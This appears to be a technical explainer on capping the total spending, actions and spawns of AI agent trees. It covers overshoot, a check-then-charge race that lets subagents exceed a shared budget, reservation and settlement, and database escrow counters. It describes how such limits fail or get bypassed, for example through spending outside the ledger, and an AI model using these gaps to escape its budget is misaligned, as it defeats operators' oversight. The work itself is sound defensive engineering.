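# Enforcing total limits on AI agents that spawn other agents

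## Agent trees, limits on their total, and overshoot

An AI agent is a language model that runs software tools in a loop to reach a goal. It reads a file or runs a command, uses the result to choose the next step, and continues until it finishes or something stops it. One of its tools may start another agent, called a subagent, which receives instructions from its parent, works in a separate conversation and returns a result. A subagent with the same tool can start its own subagents. An agent tree is an agent and all the subagents it started, directly or through other subagents.

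Splitting work this way saves time when subagents run in parallel. It also saves working memory. *LCM* (2026), a paper on managing the limited text a model can attend to at once, notes that a subagent's intermediate steps stay out of its parent's memory. But every subagent costs money and can act on the world, so people who run agent trees want to cap them. Capping each agent separately is easy. An aggregate limit, which applies to the whole tree, is harder to enforce because the agents may all be running at once and each has access only to its own spending. The main questions are whether such a limit can hold reliably and, if it fails, how far the total can exceed it in the worst case. The answers determine the size of the bill and how much an autonomous system can delete, deploy or spawn before a person steps in.

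### How trees grow

Most people still run few agents at a time. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) analysed a week's use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, in June 2026. About two thirds of users outside OpenAI never had two agents working at once. Among OpenAI's own staff, who face no quantity restrictions, 28.6% ran five or more at once at some point. *Multiagent coding is the future* (Kalzumeus Software, 2026) describes an investment fund's in-house tool that runs from two to more than a hundred copies of Anthropic's model Claude together.

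Counting sessions can miss most of the agents in a tree. Jellyfish Research's *Measuring AI Agent Concurrency* found that 84% of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, peaked at one or two sessions at once. But the data could not show subagents inside a session, and a single session can be the root of a large tree.

A tree's size depends on its fan-out, the number of subagents each agent starts, and its depth, the number of generations below the root. With fan-out b and depth d, a full tree has 1 + b + b² + … + bᵈ agents, or (bᵈ⁺¹ − 1)/(b − 1) when b is greater than 1. Suppose each agent starts five subagents and may spend $2.

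| Generations below the root | Agents in the last generation | Agents in the tree | Total spending permitted |
| :- | -: | -: | -: |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | $2 |
| 1 | 5 | 6 | $12 |
| 2 | 25 | 31 | $62 |
| 3 | 125 | 156 | $312 |
| 4 | 625 | 781 | $1,562 |
| 5 | 3,125 | 3,906 | $7,812 |

At four generations, the tree has 1 + 5 + 25 + 125 + 625 = 781 agents and can spend $1,562 without any agent exceeding its $2 cap. Four fifths of the agents are in the last generation, so adding or removing a generation changes the maximum spend about fivefold.

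Current software can reach numbers of this size. OpenClaw, an open-source agent, by default allows five active children per agent and nesting to depth five. Claude Code has let subagents start their own subagents, up to five levels deep, since June 2026, according to the changelog entry that claudefa.st quotes. *Recursive Agent Harnesses* (2026) describes a research system in which every subagent has the same tools and ability to spawn agents as its parent, with a default depth limit of three.

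A tree can also grow without branching. *LCM* describes an endless chain in which each agent passes its entire task to a subagent with an identical prompt and none does any work. Instead of a depth limit, *LCM* proposes requiring a subagent that delegates to declare which part of the work it hands over and which part it keeps, so that every handover shrinks the task. *LCM* reports no runaway delegation in its evaluation, which is encouraging but does not guarantee a bound. The rule also exempts an agent that divides its work among parallel subagents, so it does not limit fan-out.

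A low average number of subagents per agent does not make a tree safe. If each agent starts m subagents on average, and m is below 1, the expected size of the tree is 1/(1 − m), or ten agents for m = 0.9. Wang (2026) derives this in *Spawn Freely, Act Sparingly* for agents with permission to do irreversible things, and warns that a particular tree may grow much larger than expected. If m is above 1, the tree may never stop growing.

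### What a limit can count

A limit on a total covers everything since the root started, measured in money, tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) or actions. In 2026, a team of three people ran about 100 Codex instances for 30 days and used 603 billion tokens, which cost $1.3 million, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenClaw creator burned through $1.3 million in OpenAI API tokens*. The developer Peter Steinberger said that turning off a faster, more expensive mode would have cut the cost to around $300,000. A cap on tokens would not have distinguished between those two costs, so the choice of unit matters.

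Actions need their own counters, since a single command that costs little to run can do great damage. *Bounded Agents* (2026) proposes six ceilings for a chain of delegation, including depth, irreversible effects and compute cost, and a child's ceilings cannot exceed its parent's. On its own, this rule limits each line of descent but not the total across siblings, since five children could each receive a ceiling equal to their parent's. Limiting the total requires shared accounting. *AESP* (2026), a payment protocol for agents, provides this by also debiting each subagent's spending from the budget of every agent above it, so a whole subtree's spending counts against the limit at its root.

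A rate limit caps the amount per minute or per day, so the total it permits grows with time. Steinberger's month averaged about $30 a minute, and a rate limit set just above that would have allowed the whole $1.3 million.

A limit on the number of agents can cap either the agents alive at once or the total ever started, and the two are easy to confuse. *Dynamic Workflows (Claude Code)*, a third-party summary of a feature that runs many subagents from a script, lists both: 16 at once and 1,000 per run. Without the cap of 1,000, a script could start agents indefinitely, because each one that finished would make room for another. OpenAI's *Subagents* similarly warns that Codex's cap on agents open at once, six by default, does not remove the cost of deeper recursion. The effect of a cap also depends on where it applies. In OpenClaw, each subagent that starts its own children gets a separate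 execution budget for them, so the permitted number multiplies down the tree.

A depth limit prevents long chains of agents, but an agent whose subagents may not spawn can still start a thousand of them. Adding a limit on how many subagents each agent can start over its lifetime bounds the total number of agents, and a spending cap on each agent then bounds the total spending. The last column of the table above shows this bound, which is larger than most people would accept as a budget.

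### Overshoot

Overshoot is the amount by which the true total exceeds the limit. If a tree has a limit of $100 and its agents spend $112, the overshoot is $12; if they spend $90, it is zero. The true total includes everything the agents spent or did, even if no ledger recorded it.

Even a single agent can overshoot its limit. Suppose it has spent $99 of its $100, and the software records each cost only after the call to the model has returned (a post-call check). Because a dollar remains, the software lets the next call start. That call costs $4, so the overshoot is $3. When many agents run at once, several can pass the check based on the same remaining dollar.

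A guarantee about overshoot has to cover the worst case over every possible order of events. A thousand test runs without overshoot may simply have missed an order that causes it. A useful guarantee is either zero overshoot under stated conditions or a maximum overshoot, such as the cost of one call for each agent running at the time.

### Why no participant knows the total

The price of a model call depends partly on how much text the model generates, so the exact price is not known until generation ends. Until then the call is in flight, meaning the mechanism has admitted it but not yet charged for it. A tree with a hundred calls in flight has therefore spent more than its ledger shows, by an unknown amount.

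Messages also take time to arrive. *Distributed Snapshots* (Chandy and Lamport, 1985) describes what this means for processes that share no clock or memory. Each process can record only its own state and the messages it sends and receives. To learn the state of the whole system, it has to request the states of the other processes, and without a common clock they cannot all record their states at the same instant.

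In their worked example, two processes, p and q, pass one token back and forth. Suppose an observer records p while p holds the token, then records the channel between p and q after p has sent the token into it. The combined record shows two tokens. If the observer instead records the channel first, while it is empty, and records p only after p has sent the token, the combined record shows none. Similarly, an auditor who reads accounts one after another while a $10 allowance is moving from parent to child may find $20, or nothing.

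Chandy and Lamport also give a way to take a consistent snapshot. Each process records its state and then, before sending anything else, sends a marker along every outgoing channel. The receiver uses the marker to separate messages that belong in the snapshot from later ones. The method does not freeze the system, so agents keep spending while the recorded states are being collected. It works for what Chandy and Lamport call stable properties, which remain true once they have become true. For example, if a tree has spent more than $100, that stays true as long as nobody gives refunds. But if the tree has $5 left, some agent may spend it before anyone reads the result. A snapshot can therefore prove that a tree has broken its limit, but not that it still has money left.

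An admission check decides, before a call, action or spawn, whether the limit still has room for it. A single central ledger removes the need to piece together usage from separate records, but it contains only the usage that has reached it, and an agent that reads a balance and acts on it a moment later is acting on old information.

### Never too much, never too little

A mechanism that lacks the true total will sometimes err, but its designer can choose whether it tends to exceed the limit or to refuse work that would have fit within it. Suppose $10 remains and two agents each request a call that usually costs $2 but could cost $6. Allowing both could cost $12, which is $2 over the limit. Allowing only one keeps spending within the limit, but usually means refusing a call that there was enough money for.

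The safe choice can leave most of the budget unused. To hold the 781-agent tree to $100 with per-agent caps alone, an operator would have to cap each agent at about 13 cents. If the task then needed only three agents, they would have to stop after spending 38 cents in total, with more than $99 unspent. Stranded budget is money allotted to an agent that has no use for it while another agent has to stop.

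The size of this waste depends on when the system deducts from the budget. Wang studies a budget measured in probability of catastrophe. Deducting from it whenever an agent starts a subagent uses up allowance on branches that the parent later discards. Wang proposes letting subagents explore in a sandbox without any deduction, and deducting from the shared budget only when one of them requests the power to do something irreversible. With the same deduction amounts and the same gate, this never permits less than deducting at the start, because the branches that receive such power are a subset of the branches that exist. The method depends on a sandbox that prevents the harm in question. It doesn't save money, because sandboxed subagents still use compute, which needs its own budget.

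The harm from refusing a subagent depends on the work refused. Zhang (2026), in *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?*, compared single agents with teams at building whole programs. On randomly drawn tasks, parallel subagents raised the pass rate on hidden tests by only about 1 to 5 percentage points, at up to 3.8 times the cost, so an operator who refused them would lose little. The gain was larger on hard tasks, where a strict limit would sacrifice more. The harm from overshoot varies just as widely, from the nuisance of an extra $12 on an invoice to a deletion that may be irreversible.

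### Three conditions for a guarantee

Wang's main theorem illustrates what a guarantee of zero overshoot requires. Before each irreversible step, a governor sets an allowance at least as large as the probability that the step causes a catastrophe, given everything known at that point. It approves steps only while the allowances sum to no more than the budget δ. The probability of any catastrophe in the tree is then at most δ, whatever the tree's shape and however its branches depend on one another. The proof just adds up the allowances, but the assumptions are hard to satisfy, and they have counterparts for limits on money, actions and agents.

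Everything the limit counts must go through the check. In Wang's model, the sandbox ensures this. Otherwise, a subagent could do harm without going through the governor and would never appear in the sum. A spending limit would have a similar gap if a subagent could pay through an account the ledger does not cover. Coverage is the share of spending, actions or spawns that goes through the mechanism.

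Concurrent checks must not count the same remaining budget twice. Wang's governor approves a request and debits the budget in one transaction, and parents may pass parts of the budget down the tree but never copy them. *L3M* (2026), a runtime for agents that extend themselves, similarly refuses to let a parent lend its children more "fuel" than it has left. Such a rule can fail if two requests both read the balance before either deduction takes effect, because each may fit within the balance even though together they exceed it.

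The maximum that each admitted step can add to the total must also be known; an average is not enough. In an example of Wang's, half of the candidate branches are harmless and half cause harm with probability 2r. A monitor that assigns r to every branch is right on average, but if the parent can tell the two kinds apart and activates only the dangerous ones, each is charged at half its actual risk. A dollar budget can fail for the same reason. *Retrieval-Conditioned Topology Selection with Provable Budget Conservation for Multi-Agent Code Generation* (2026) proves that a tree stays within its root's budget if every parent's budget covers its own costs plus the budgets of its children. The proof works upward from agents without children, assuming that each of these stays within its own budget. If such an agent's last call can cost more than the agent has left, that assumption is false and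 the tree's total has no proven bound.

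## Three subagents sharing one budget: an experiment

Sajjad Khan's *Token Budgets* (2026) tests whether agents running at the same time can share a budget without exceeding it. Khan collected public reports of agent software that overspent, reproduced one of the faults with three subagents sharing a budget of a fraction of a cent, and built a Rust library to prevent it. The library's guarantee depends on two of the conditions described above: concurrent checks must not count the same money twice, and every call must have a known maximum cost.

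### A catalogue of overruns

The reports come from the issue trackers of 21 open-source projects for building or running agents, among them LangChain, CrewAI and AutoGen. Khan kept 110 entries dating from 2023 to April 2026. Of these, 63 are confirmed incidents, in which a user reported an overrun with reproducible symptoms. The other 47 are 28 gaps that maintainers acknowledged, 14 requests for a budget feature and 5 borderline cases. One user's loss of about $2,150 makes up most of the catalogue's total in dollars. A fault in Claude Code cost another user $235 in four days.

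The catalogue shows that the same faults recur in software written by different teams, but not how common overruns are. Khan considered only projects with at least 1,000 GitHub stars that either offered a budget setting or had an issue about runaway spending, then searched them for terms such as "runaway" and "infinite loop". This search leaves out runs that went well, which a failure rate would have to count. As a check, Khan picked 20 projects by popularity alone and found similar reports in 12 of them, though only one person classified those reports.

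Khan also sorted the 110 entries by cause. Retry loops are the largest group, with 27 entries. Delegation fan-out, in which a parent's subagents overspend together, has 11 entries from six frameworks. A second person sorted the entries without seeing Khan's choices and often disagreed. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.44. It was 0.84 when they classified each entry as a fixed bug, an unfixed bug, a maintainer's comment or a feature request. Many incidents have more than one cause, since a subagent can also be stuck in a retry loop, so 11 of 110 is a rough count of fan-out and a poor guide to its share of all overruns.

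### The race between checking and charging

To reproduce the delegation fault, Khan had a parent start three children at once. Each child made one call to Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. The children shared a budget of $0.0006, or 60 of the $0.00001 units that the paper calls micro-cents. The software estimated each call at 31 units, but each actually cost 23, so the budget could pay for two calls (46) but not three (69).

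In the faulty version, written in Python, a child checks that recorded spending plus 31 is at most 60. It then calls the model and records the cost when the answer arrives. Python's asyncio library runs such tasks on a single thread and switches to another task whenever one has to wait. The first child passes the check, sends its request and waits. Recorded spending is still zero, so the second and third children pass the check too. All three calls go ahead and cost 69 in total, 9 over the limit.

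This happened in all 30 trials. It doesn't depend on unlucky timing, because the code waits for the model between checking the budget and charging it. But the fault is easy to miss in testing. Khan repeated the experiment with budgets of 50, 60, 69 and 100, and the faulty code exceeded only the first two, so a developer who tested it with a budget of 100 would have found nothing wrong.

Khan compared the faulty version with four others, running each 30 times:

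| Version | Budget | Children admitted | Spent | Trials over the limit |
| :- | -: | -: | -: | -: |
| Python, shared budget, no lock | 60 | 3 of 3 | 69 | 30 |
| Python, shared budget, lock and reservation | 60 | 1 of 3 | 23 | 0 |
| Rust, budget split three ways | 60 | 0 of 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Rust, budget split three ways | 100 | 3 of 3 | 69 | 0 |
| Rust, shared budget, lock and reservation | 60 | 1 of 3 | 1 | 0 |

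In the second version, each child deducts its estimate from the budget before calling the model. A lock lets only one child deduct at a time. The first child deducts 31, which leaves 29, so the software refuses the other two, which need 31 each. The last version does the same in Rust, and it also admitted only one child. It spent only 1 because Khan used a much shorter prompt, so its spending is not comparable with the rest.

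Splitting the budget gives each child an allowance that only it can use. With a budget of 60, each child gets 20, which is less than both the true cost of 23 and the estimate, so no child can do anything. With a budget of 100, each gets 33 and all three go ahead. A shared budget needs only 31 to admit its first call, while an equal three-way split needs 93.

None of the safe versions made full use of the 60. The locked versions admitted only one call, though two would have fit, because the software refused the other two children while the first still held its 31. If the refused children had waited, the first call's charge of 23 would have left 37, enough to admit a second. A third would then have needed 31 when only 14 remained.

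The 30 trials amount to far fewer than 30 independent observations. Khan ran them at temperature 0, which removes almost all randomness from a model's output, so each trial nearly repeats the last. Khan presents the result as a demonstration of how the race works rather than as statistics, which seems right, since the sequence of events completely explains the outcome. Khan also wrote the faulty code for the experiment instead of taking it from a real product, so the catalogue is the only evidence that developers make this mistake in practice.

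### How far the total can go

The overshoot of 9 depends on Khan's numbers, but the worst case for any check of this kind has a simple formula. Suppose the check admits a call whenever recorded spending plus an estimate e is at most the budget B, and leaves calls in flight out of the sum. Consider the last call it ever admits. At that moment recorded spending is at most B − e, or the check would have refused. Every other cost in the final total belongs to a call in flight, counting the one just admitted. If at most k calls are in flight and each costs at most c, then

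total ≤ B − e + kc

and the overshoot is at most kc − e, or zero if that is negative.

The formula gives a bound of 60 − 31 + 3 × 23 = 98 for the experiment. The children spent only 69 because recorded spending started at zero. If the parent had already spent 29, each child would still have passed the check (29 + 31 = 60) and the total would have reached 98, so the bound cannot be tightened.

When a single agent makes one call at a time, k is 1 and the overshoot is zero as long as the estimate is at least the true cost. Khan confirmed this with a four-line Python counter, which stayed within its budget in all 30 single-agent trials. A post-call check uses no estimate, so e is zero and the overshoot can approach the full cost of all calls in flight.

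The bound grows with k, which the check does not limit, so there is no bound if agents can start subagents without limit. If all 781 agents in the tree from the previous section called the model at the same moment, the total could reach 29 + 781 × 23 = 17,992 with the experiment's figures, about 300 times the budget. With a $100 budget and calls that cost at most $1, correctly estimated at $1, the same tree could spend $880.

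An operator who relies on the formula therefore also needs to limit the number of calls in flight, and a carelessly written counter for that limit would have the same race condition. Counting calls is easier than pricing them, though, because each call adds exactly one. A lock that covers both the comparison and the increment makes the count exact without any estimate. The operator has to count calls rather than agents, because an agent that abandons a slow call and retries may have two in flight.

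### Reservation and settlement

The locked versions in Khan's experiment avoid the problem by counting calls in flight from the start. The procedure has four steps:

1. Before the call, the software computes the most it could cost: an upper estimate of the input tokens at the input price, plus the maximum number of output tokens at the output price.
2. It compares this amount with the remaining budget and deducts it, in one step that no other agent can interrupt. If the amount does not fit, it refuses the call. The deduction is the reservation.
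3. It releases the lock and makes the call, so other agents can reserve and call in the meantime.
4. When the answer arrives, it computes the actual cost from the provider's usage report and returns the difference to the budget. This is settlement.

In the experiment, the balance falls from 60 to 29 at the reservation and rises to 37 at settlement. Throughout, the balance, the open reservations and the settled charges add up to 60. Since the balance cannot fall below zero, reservations and charges together never exceed 60. If no call uses more than its reservation, the true total cannot exceed 60 either, however many agents are running, so the bound does not depend on k.

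A lock without a reservation is not enough. *token_budget_pool*, another Rust library for sharing a budget between concurrent calls, updates its totals one at a time, so the updates don't interfere with one another. But the program records each call's cost only after the response, so calls in flight are not counted. *Agent libOS* (2026), a runtime for agents, has a preliminary check that rejects calls too large to fit the budget but reserves nothing, and a separate step that makes the reservation.

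Calls that fail midway need their own rule, because the provider may have charged for them. Khan's library never returns the reservation of a failed call. *Agent libOS* returns it only when the call certainly never started, and charges the maximum if the outcome is unclear and there is no better measurement. Both rules can waste budget but cannot cause an overshoot.

### Four assumptions about the provider

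Khan proves that the total stays within the budget under five assumptions. One concerns arithmetic overflow in the software. The other four concern the provider: the input estimate is never too low, the provider never bills more output tokens than the cap allows, it never reports less usage than it bills, and prices do not rise during the run.

If a call costs more than its reservation, the overspend is still limited as long as settlement charges the excess. By the same reasoning as before, if each call reserves r and costs up to c, the total is at most B + k(c − r), so the bound depends on k again when reservations are too low.

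Input is the easiest part to estimate. A token covers at least one byte of text, so a request's length in bytes is an upper limit on its tokens, provided the software measures everything the model receives. Anthropic's *adaptive thinking*, a guide to how Claude models reason, mentions a special system prompt that Anthropic adds whenever thinking is active, so the model can receive text that is not in the developer's request. Khan's library applies a safety factor of two for Anthropic's models and did not underestimate any of 243 test prompts. On tasks involving tools, a cruder estimator that Khan wrote in Python let spending reach 168% of the cap with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 153% with a Llama model. OpenAI offers a service that returns the exact input count before a call, including images and tool definitions, but it requires an additional request.

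The output assumption is harder to satisfy because of reasoning tokens, which a model generates while working towards its answer and the user mostly cannot see. Khan puts them at 5 to 50 times the visible text. According to OpenAI's current guide to reasoning models, the output cap covers reasoning and visible text together, and Anthropic's current documentation describes its own cap as a hard limit on both. This contradicts Khan's argument that the output cap does not limit reasoning tokens and that reasoning models therefore break the assumption by design. Anthropic's *Extended thinking* also calls the separate thinking budget a target rather than a strict cap, although Khan recommends it as a firm control. A safe reservation should therefore use the overall output cap, since an estimate based on the length of visible answers will be far too low.

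However, that cap makes reservations large. OpenAI advises developers new to these models to leave at least 25,000 tokens for reasoning and output. At $15 per million output tokens, the price of GPT-5.6 Terra in July 2026, this means reserving 37.5 cents for every call, even if the answer is one word. A $100 budget could then cover at most 266 calls at once. A lower cap allows more calls but may cut the model off while it is still reasoning, and then the user pays and gets no answer. The cap applies to each request, so an agent that calls the model 50 times needs 50 reservations.

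Users can also be billed for more tokens than the cap allows, even when the model stays within it. In *Gpt-5.6*, a July 2026 thread on OpenAI's developer forum, the user Ben_B described asking GPT-5.6 Terra for a chess move with an output cap of 128,000 tokens. The model used 21,064 reasoning tokens and answered in four characters, but the usage report listed 466,818 output tokens. A second user set a cap of 16,384. Generation stopped at exactly that number, but the report listed 273,250. Ben_B was billed about $320 for output that Ben_B estimated at $36, and the bill matched the inflated reports to a tenth of a cent. The users think the software added the running total again after each block of reasoning. An OpenAI employee asked for details and escalated the case.

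On these figures, the software would have reserved $1.92 for the output of Ben_B's call, but the charge would have been $7.00. The usage report matched the bill, so settlement would have recorded the right amount, but only after the call had exceeded its reservation by $5.08. Ten such calls running at once could have put a tree about $51 over its limit.

Usage reports that are too low are more dangerous, because the ledger never records the missing spending. Khan cites four issues in one framework, Pydantic AI, where usage data were missing or wrong, and notes that a cancelled response may never deliver its final count. Khan used costs from real calls to simulate 1,000 runs at each of several levels of under-reporting. With accurate reports, no run exceeded the budget. When reports showed half the true cost, 666 runs exceeded it, by up to 39%. When they showed a fifth, every run did, by 138%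 on average.

The overshoot would be worse with larger budgets. In the runs where reported costs were a fifth of true costs, average spending was 2.38 times the budget, so the ledger had recorded only about 48% of the budget when it refused the next call. A single reservation must have taken up roughly half the budget. In a tree whose budget covers thousands of calls, the ledger would record close to 100% of the budget before refusing a call, and true spending would approach five times the limit. In Khan's simulation, checking the ledger against the provider's actual bill after every three calls cut the average overshoot from 138% to 23%. An operator who does not trust the reports can also skip settlement and treat each reservation as final. The limit then no longer depends on accurate reports, but the budget runs out much sooner.

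Providers have an incentive to overcount tokens. *Token Inflation* (2026) examines how a dishonest provider could overstate hidden reasoning, which users cannot inspect, and finds that one statistical audit can miss inflation of about 51%. Such inflation would cheat the customer but would not by itself break a dollar limit. As long as the inflated count stays within the output cap, the tree reaches its limit after doing less work.

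Khan says little about price changes except to keep track of them, and prices will rarely change while a tree of agents runs for an hour. Price differences within a single provider may matter more. OpenAI's pro mode bills for additional model work, so an estimate of its cost based on past use of the standard mode would be too low.

A reservation needs only the maximum for the next call, which an output cap can supply, so it doesn't require a forecast for the whole task. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) asked coding agents to predict their own token use before starting and found this challenging for every model tested. *TokenCast* (2026) updates a forecast while the agent works, without further calls to a model, but covers only agents that proceed one step at a time. Such forecasts can help someone decide whether to start a task.

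### Reservation compared with other controls

Khan also compared a reservation-based budget with five controls that developers already use. The task was a retry loop with a $0.02 limit, and Khan ran each control 30 times with Claude Sonnet 4. All five controls exceeded the limit in every run, while the reservation-based budget never did.

The five controls failed for two reasons. The built-in limits of LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen count steps or turns, not money, so they stop an agent after a set number of calls whatever the calls cost. In a further test with a limit of $0.0054, the same CrewAI setting used 80% of the budget with GPT-4o mini and 1,395% with Claude Haiku 4.5. Khan concedes that testing a step counter against a dollar limit is a little unfair, but the catalogue shows that developers use step counters to limit spending. The other two controls, a cost tracker added to LangGraph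 and the LiteLLM proxy, count money but check the total only after each call. In the further test they exceeded the limit by between 5% and 68%.

The reservation's perfect record includes runs in which the agent did no work. With Claude Haiku 4.5 and the $0.0054 limit, the budget was smaller than one cautious reservation, so Khan's library refused the first call and spent nothing. The main comparison also used temperature 0, so its 30 runs were again close to repetitions. Better evidence comes from 160 runs with two models at temperatures up to 1.0, in which the library never exceeded its limit and never refused a call it should have admitted. But every workload was some form of retry loop, and Khan has no results from a company using the library in production.

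### The price of caution

Across 5,190 real calls, Khan's standard estimator reserved 6.20 times the actual cost on average. The median was 2.51, so a minority of calls with very large reservations raised the average. An adaptive estimator, which learns from earlier calls, lowered the median to 2.11. Counting the input with the provider's own tokenizer reduced the ratio to between 1.0 and 1.1, but added roughly 0.9 to 1.7 seconds to each call. An exact input count doesn't predict the length of the answer, so such a low ratio is plausible only if answers run close to their output cap or input makes up most of the bill.

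Settlement returns the excess from each reservation, so reserving six times the actual cost does not waste five sixths of the budget. In Khan's test with Rig, a Rust framework for agents, an agent with a $0.05 limit completed 22 of 40 small tasks for $0.0404 before the library refused the rest. Each call cost about $0.0018 and reservations averaged 5.64 times the actual cost, so a typical reservation was about $0.0104, slightly more than the $0.0096 left at the end. When calls run one after another, the unspent remainder is always smaller than one reservation, so it is a tiny share of a budget that covers thousands of calls.

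Cautious reservations constrain parallel agents more, because every call holds its full reservation until it finishes. If calls cost 50 cents and the software reserves $3.10 for each, a $100 budget allows 32 at once instead of 200. The tree can still spend nearly all of its money, but more slowly, and only if refused agents wait and try again. Khan also ran four subagents concurrently on a shared $0.05. They stayed within the limit, spending $0.0400 in total, but the budget went to whichever agent asked first, and they completed 11, 4, 6 and 2 calls.

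### What Rust adds to a correct lock

In the delegation experiment, a correct lock in Python prevented the overshoot just as well as Khan's Rust library did. At a limit of $0.02, a locked Python counter and Agent Contracts, a Python framework with the same kind of advance check, also matched the Rust library. The difference is that a Python program will still run if the programmer forgets the lock.

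Rust makes the mistake harder because its compiler tracks which part of a program owns each value. Once a value has moved to another part, the old name for it no longer works. Khan's budget follows this rule, and the library offers no way to copy it. Spending from a budget uses up the old value and produces a new one with the remainder. Splitting it uses up the parent's budget and produces two smaller ones. Khan translated the faulty Python program into Rust in three ways: giving the same budget to two children, copying it, and using the parent's budget after a split. The compiler rejected all three, catching the fault before the program could spend anything.

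The compiler checks who owns a budget but not whether the estimates are high enough, so all four assumptions about the provider remain. Any code that can call the function that creates budgets can create more of them, so Khan restricts that function to a small part of the program that people can review. Code marked as unsafe can bypass the ownership rules, and a typical Rust agent project relies on more than a hundred outside packages that may contain such code. Most of the catalogue comes from Python frameworks, which would need rewriting to benefit.

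The protection also works only within a single running program. If an operator runs the same agent software on several machines, each copy has its own ledger, and the ownership rules cannot stop two copies from spending the same dollar. Khan sketches a central service that would lend reservations to each machine, but leaves its full implementation and testing to later work.

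## Dividing an allowance in advance: escrow and bounded counters

A central ledger could stop copies of an agent program on different machines from spending the same dollar. But every call would then have to wait for a reply from the ledger, and no agent could start a call while the ledger was unreachable. Database researchers solved this problem decades ago for stock counts and bank balances by dividing the total in advance, so that each site checks only its own share before spending.

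### Escrow within one database

A conventional database locks a record while a transaction changes it, so a transaction that takes minutes blocks any others that need the record. In *The Escrow Transactional Method* (1986), O'Neil proposed locking only the quantity that the transaction may need. A program places that quantity in escrow, draws on it while it works, and returns what is left when it finishes, or the whole quantity if it aborts. Khan's locked budgets likewise reserve an amount first and settle it afterward.

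O'Neil's method also handles deposits that may never arrive. The database stores the lowest and the highest balance that could result from the unfinished transactions. The lowest assumes that every withdrawal goes through and every deposit fails, and the highest assumes the reverse. O'Neil's example starts with 100 items in stock:

| Event | Lowest possible stock | Highest possible stock |
| :- | -: | -: |
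| Start | 100 | 100 |
| Transaction 1 sets aside 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Transaction 2 sets aside 20 | 30 | 100 |
| Transaction 3 announces a deposit of 30 | 30 | 130 |
| Transaction 1 completes | 30 | 80 |
| Transaction 2 gives up | 50 | 80 |
| Transaction 3 completes | 80 | 80 |

The database approves a withdrawal only if the lowest value stays within the limit. The announced deposit raises only the highest value, so nobody can spend it before it arrives. Likewise, an agent budget should not let agents spend a refund that a provider has promised until the provider pays it.

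After a crash, the database normally cancels unfinished withdrawals and returns what they had set aside. O'Neil offers an option that writes the escrow to disk before the program continues, so the escrow survives a crash. A spending limit needs this option because the provider may still charge for a model call that was under way when the ledger crashed.

O'Neil's database immediately refuses a request that does not fit, because letting it wait can cause a deadlock. Suppose two agents have each set aside $4 of a $10 budget, and each needs $3 more to finish. Only $2 remains, so both wait for money that neither will release. According to O'Neil, detecting such deadlocks is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case, and a simple timeout may be more practical. An operator who lets refused agents wait and retry therefore needs a rule for when they should give up.

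O'Neil compares the method to a company closing a deal abroad over unreliable communication links. The company moves the money for the deal into a separate account and keeps using the rest, rather than freezing its whole bank account until the deal is done. Similarly, a subtree with its own allowance can keep working after it loses contact with the root, and the root can keep spending what it still holds.

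### Moving a limit between two sites

Barbará-Millá and Garcia-Molina (1994), in *The Demarcation Protocol*, applied the idea to data at separate sites. In their example, two air bases have 80 aircraft each and must keep at least 100 between them. If each base keeps at least 50, it can send away 30 without consulting the other. The bases can later change these minimums. A base can safely raise its minimum at any time, but it can lower it only after the other base has raised its minimum by the same amount.

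With spending caps, the directions are reversed. Suppose two agents share $100 and each has a cap of $50. To move $10, the giver lowers its cap to $40 and then sends a message that allows the receiver to raise its cap to $60. While the message is in transit, the caps add up to $90. If it never arrives, neither agent can spend that $10, but their total spending still cannot exceed $100. If the receiver raised its cap first, the caps would briefly add up to $110, and the agents could spend that much.

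Each message contains the change in the limit, not the new limit, so messages can arrive in any order. But in the protocol's proof, each increase corresponds to one earlier decrease. If the same message arrived twice, the receiver would raise its cap to $70 while the giver's stayed at $40. A network that resends messages therefore needs a way to discard duplicates.

Barbará-Millá and Garcia-Molina also estimated, from assumed values rather than measurements of a running system, how much faster their protocol is than two-phase commit, in which both sites lock their data and agree on every transaction. When no transaction reached a limit, their protocol would handle 563 light transactions a second, compared with 308 for two-phase commit, but only 16.6 heavy ones, compared with 13.3. Agents resemble the heavy case because model calls often take seconds. For them, the larger benefit is that one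 site can keep working while the other is down.

### A counter without a centre

Balegas, Serra and colleagues (2015), in *Extending Eventually Consistent Cloud Databases for Enforcing Numeric Invariants*, extended the method to any number of sites and removed the danger from duplicate messages. Their bounded counter exists as a copy, or replica, in each of several data centres. Each replica holds some of the rights to reduce the counter, and its record consists of a grid R and a list U:

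- R[i][i] is the number of rights created at replica i.
- R[i][j] is the total that replica i has ever given to replica j.
- U[i] is the total that replica i has ever used.

The rights that replica i now holds are

R[i][i] + (sum of R[j][i] over all other j) − (sum of R[i][j] over all other j) − U[i].

In the paper's example, a stock of 40 must not fall below 10, which creates 30 rights at replica 0. Replica 0 gives 10 each to replicas 1 and 2 and uses 5, so it holds 5. Replica 1 creates one right by adding an item to the stock and uses 4, so it holds 7. Replica 2 uses 2, so it holds 8. The 20 remaining rights equal the current stock of 30 minus the minimum of 10.

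Only replica i changes row i of R and entry i of U, and those numbers never go down. When two replicas exchange records, each keeps the larger of the two values for every entry. Duplicate messages are therefore harmless. If replica 1 receives the same message twice, and it records that replica 0 has given replica 1 a total of 10, the total remains 10. A replica's record always includes everything it has used or given away, but may not yet include rights it recently received from another replica. The replica can therefore underestimate its rights but never overestimate them.

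This argument holds only if each replica processes its own operations one at a time. Otherwise two requests could use the same right, as in Khan's race. The database must also merge concurrent records and never overwrite one with another.

Replicas transfer rights to each other in the background. A replica that is running low asks one with more rights for half the difference between them, and the second replica never transfers more than half of what it has. If a request still needs more rights than its replica holds, the replica can try to get them while the request waits, which makes that request slow.

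Balegas and colleagues tested the design in three Amazon data centres, with round-trip times of 80 to 163 milliseconds between them. They set a counter to 6,000 and had clients reduce it to zero. The bounded counter never passed its limit, but an ordinary replicated counter did because clients read the value before subtracting from it, and the excess grew with the number of clients. The faster of the two bounded-counter designs added only about 2 milliseconds to each operation under light load. A few operations took much longer, mostly near the end, when replicas had to transfer the last remaining rights to one another.

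They also tested a counter kept in a single data centre, which never passed its limit either. Distant clients had to wait for every operation, and with 200 clients, 90% of updates failed because they collided with other updates. A central ledger that queued requests would avoid the collisions, but distant clients would still have to wait for their requests to travel to it and back.

### Why the total holds

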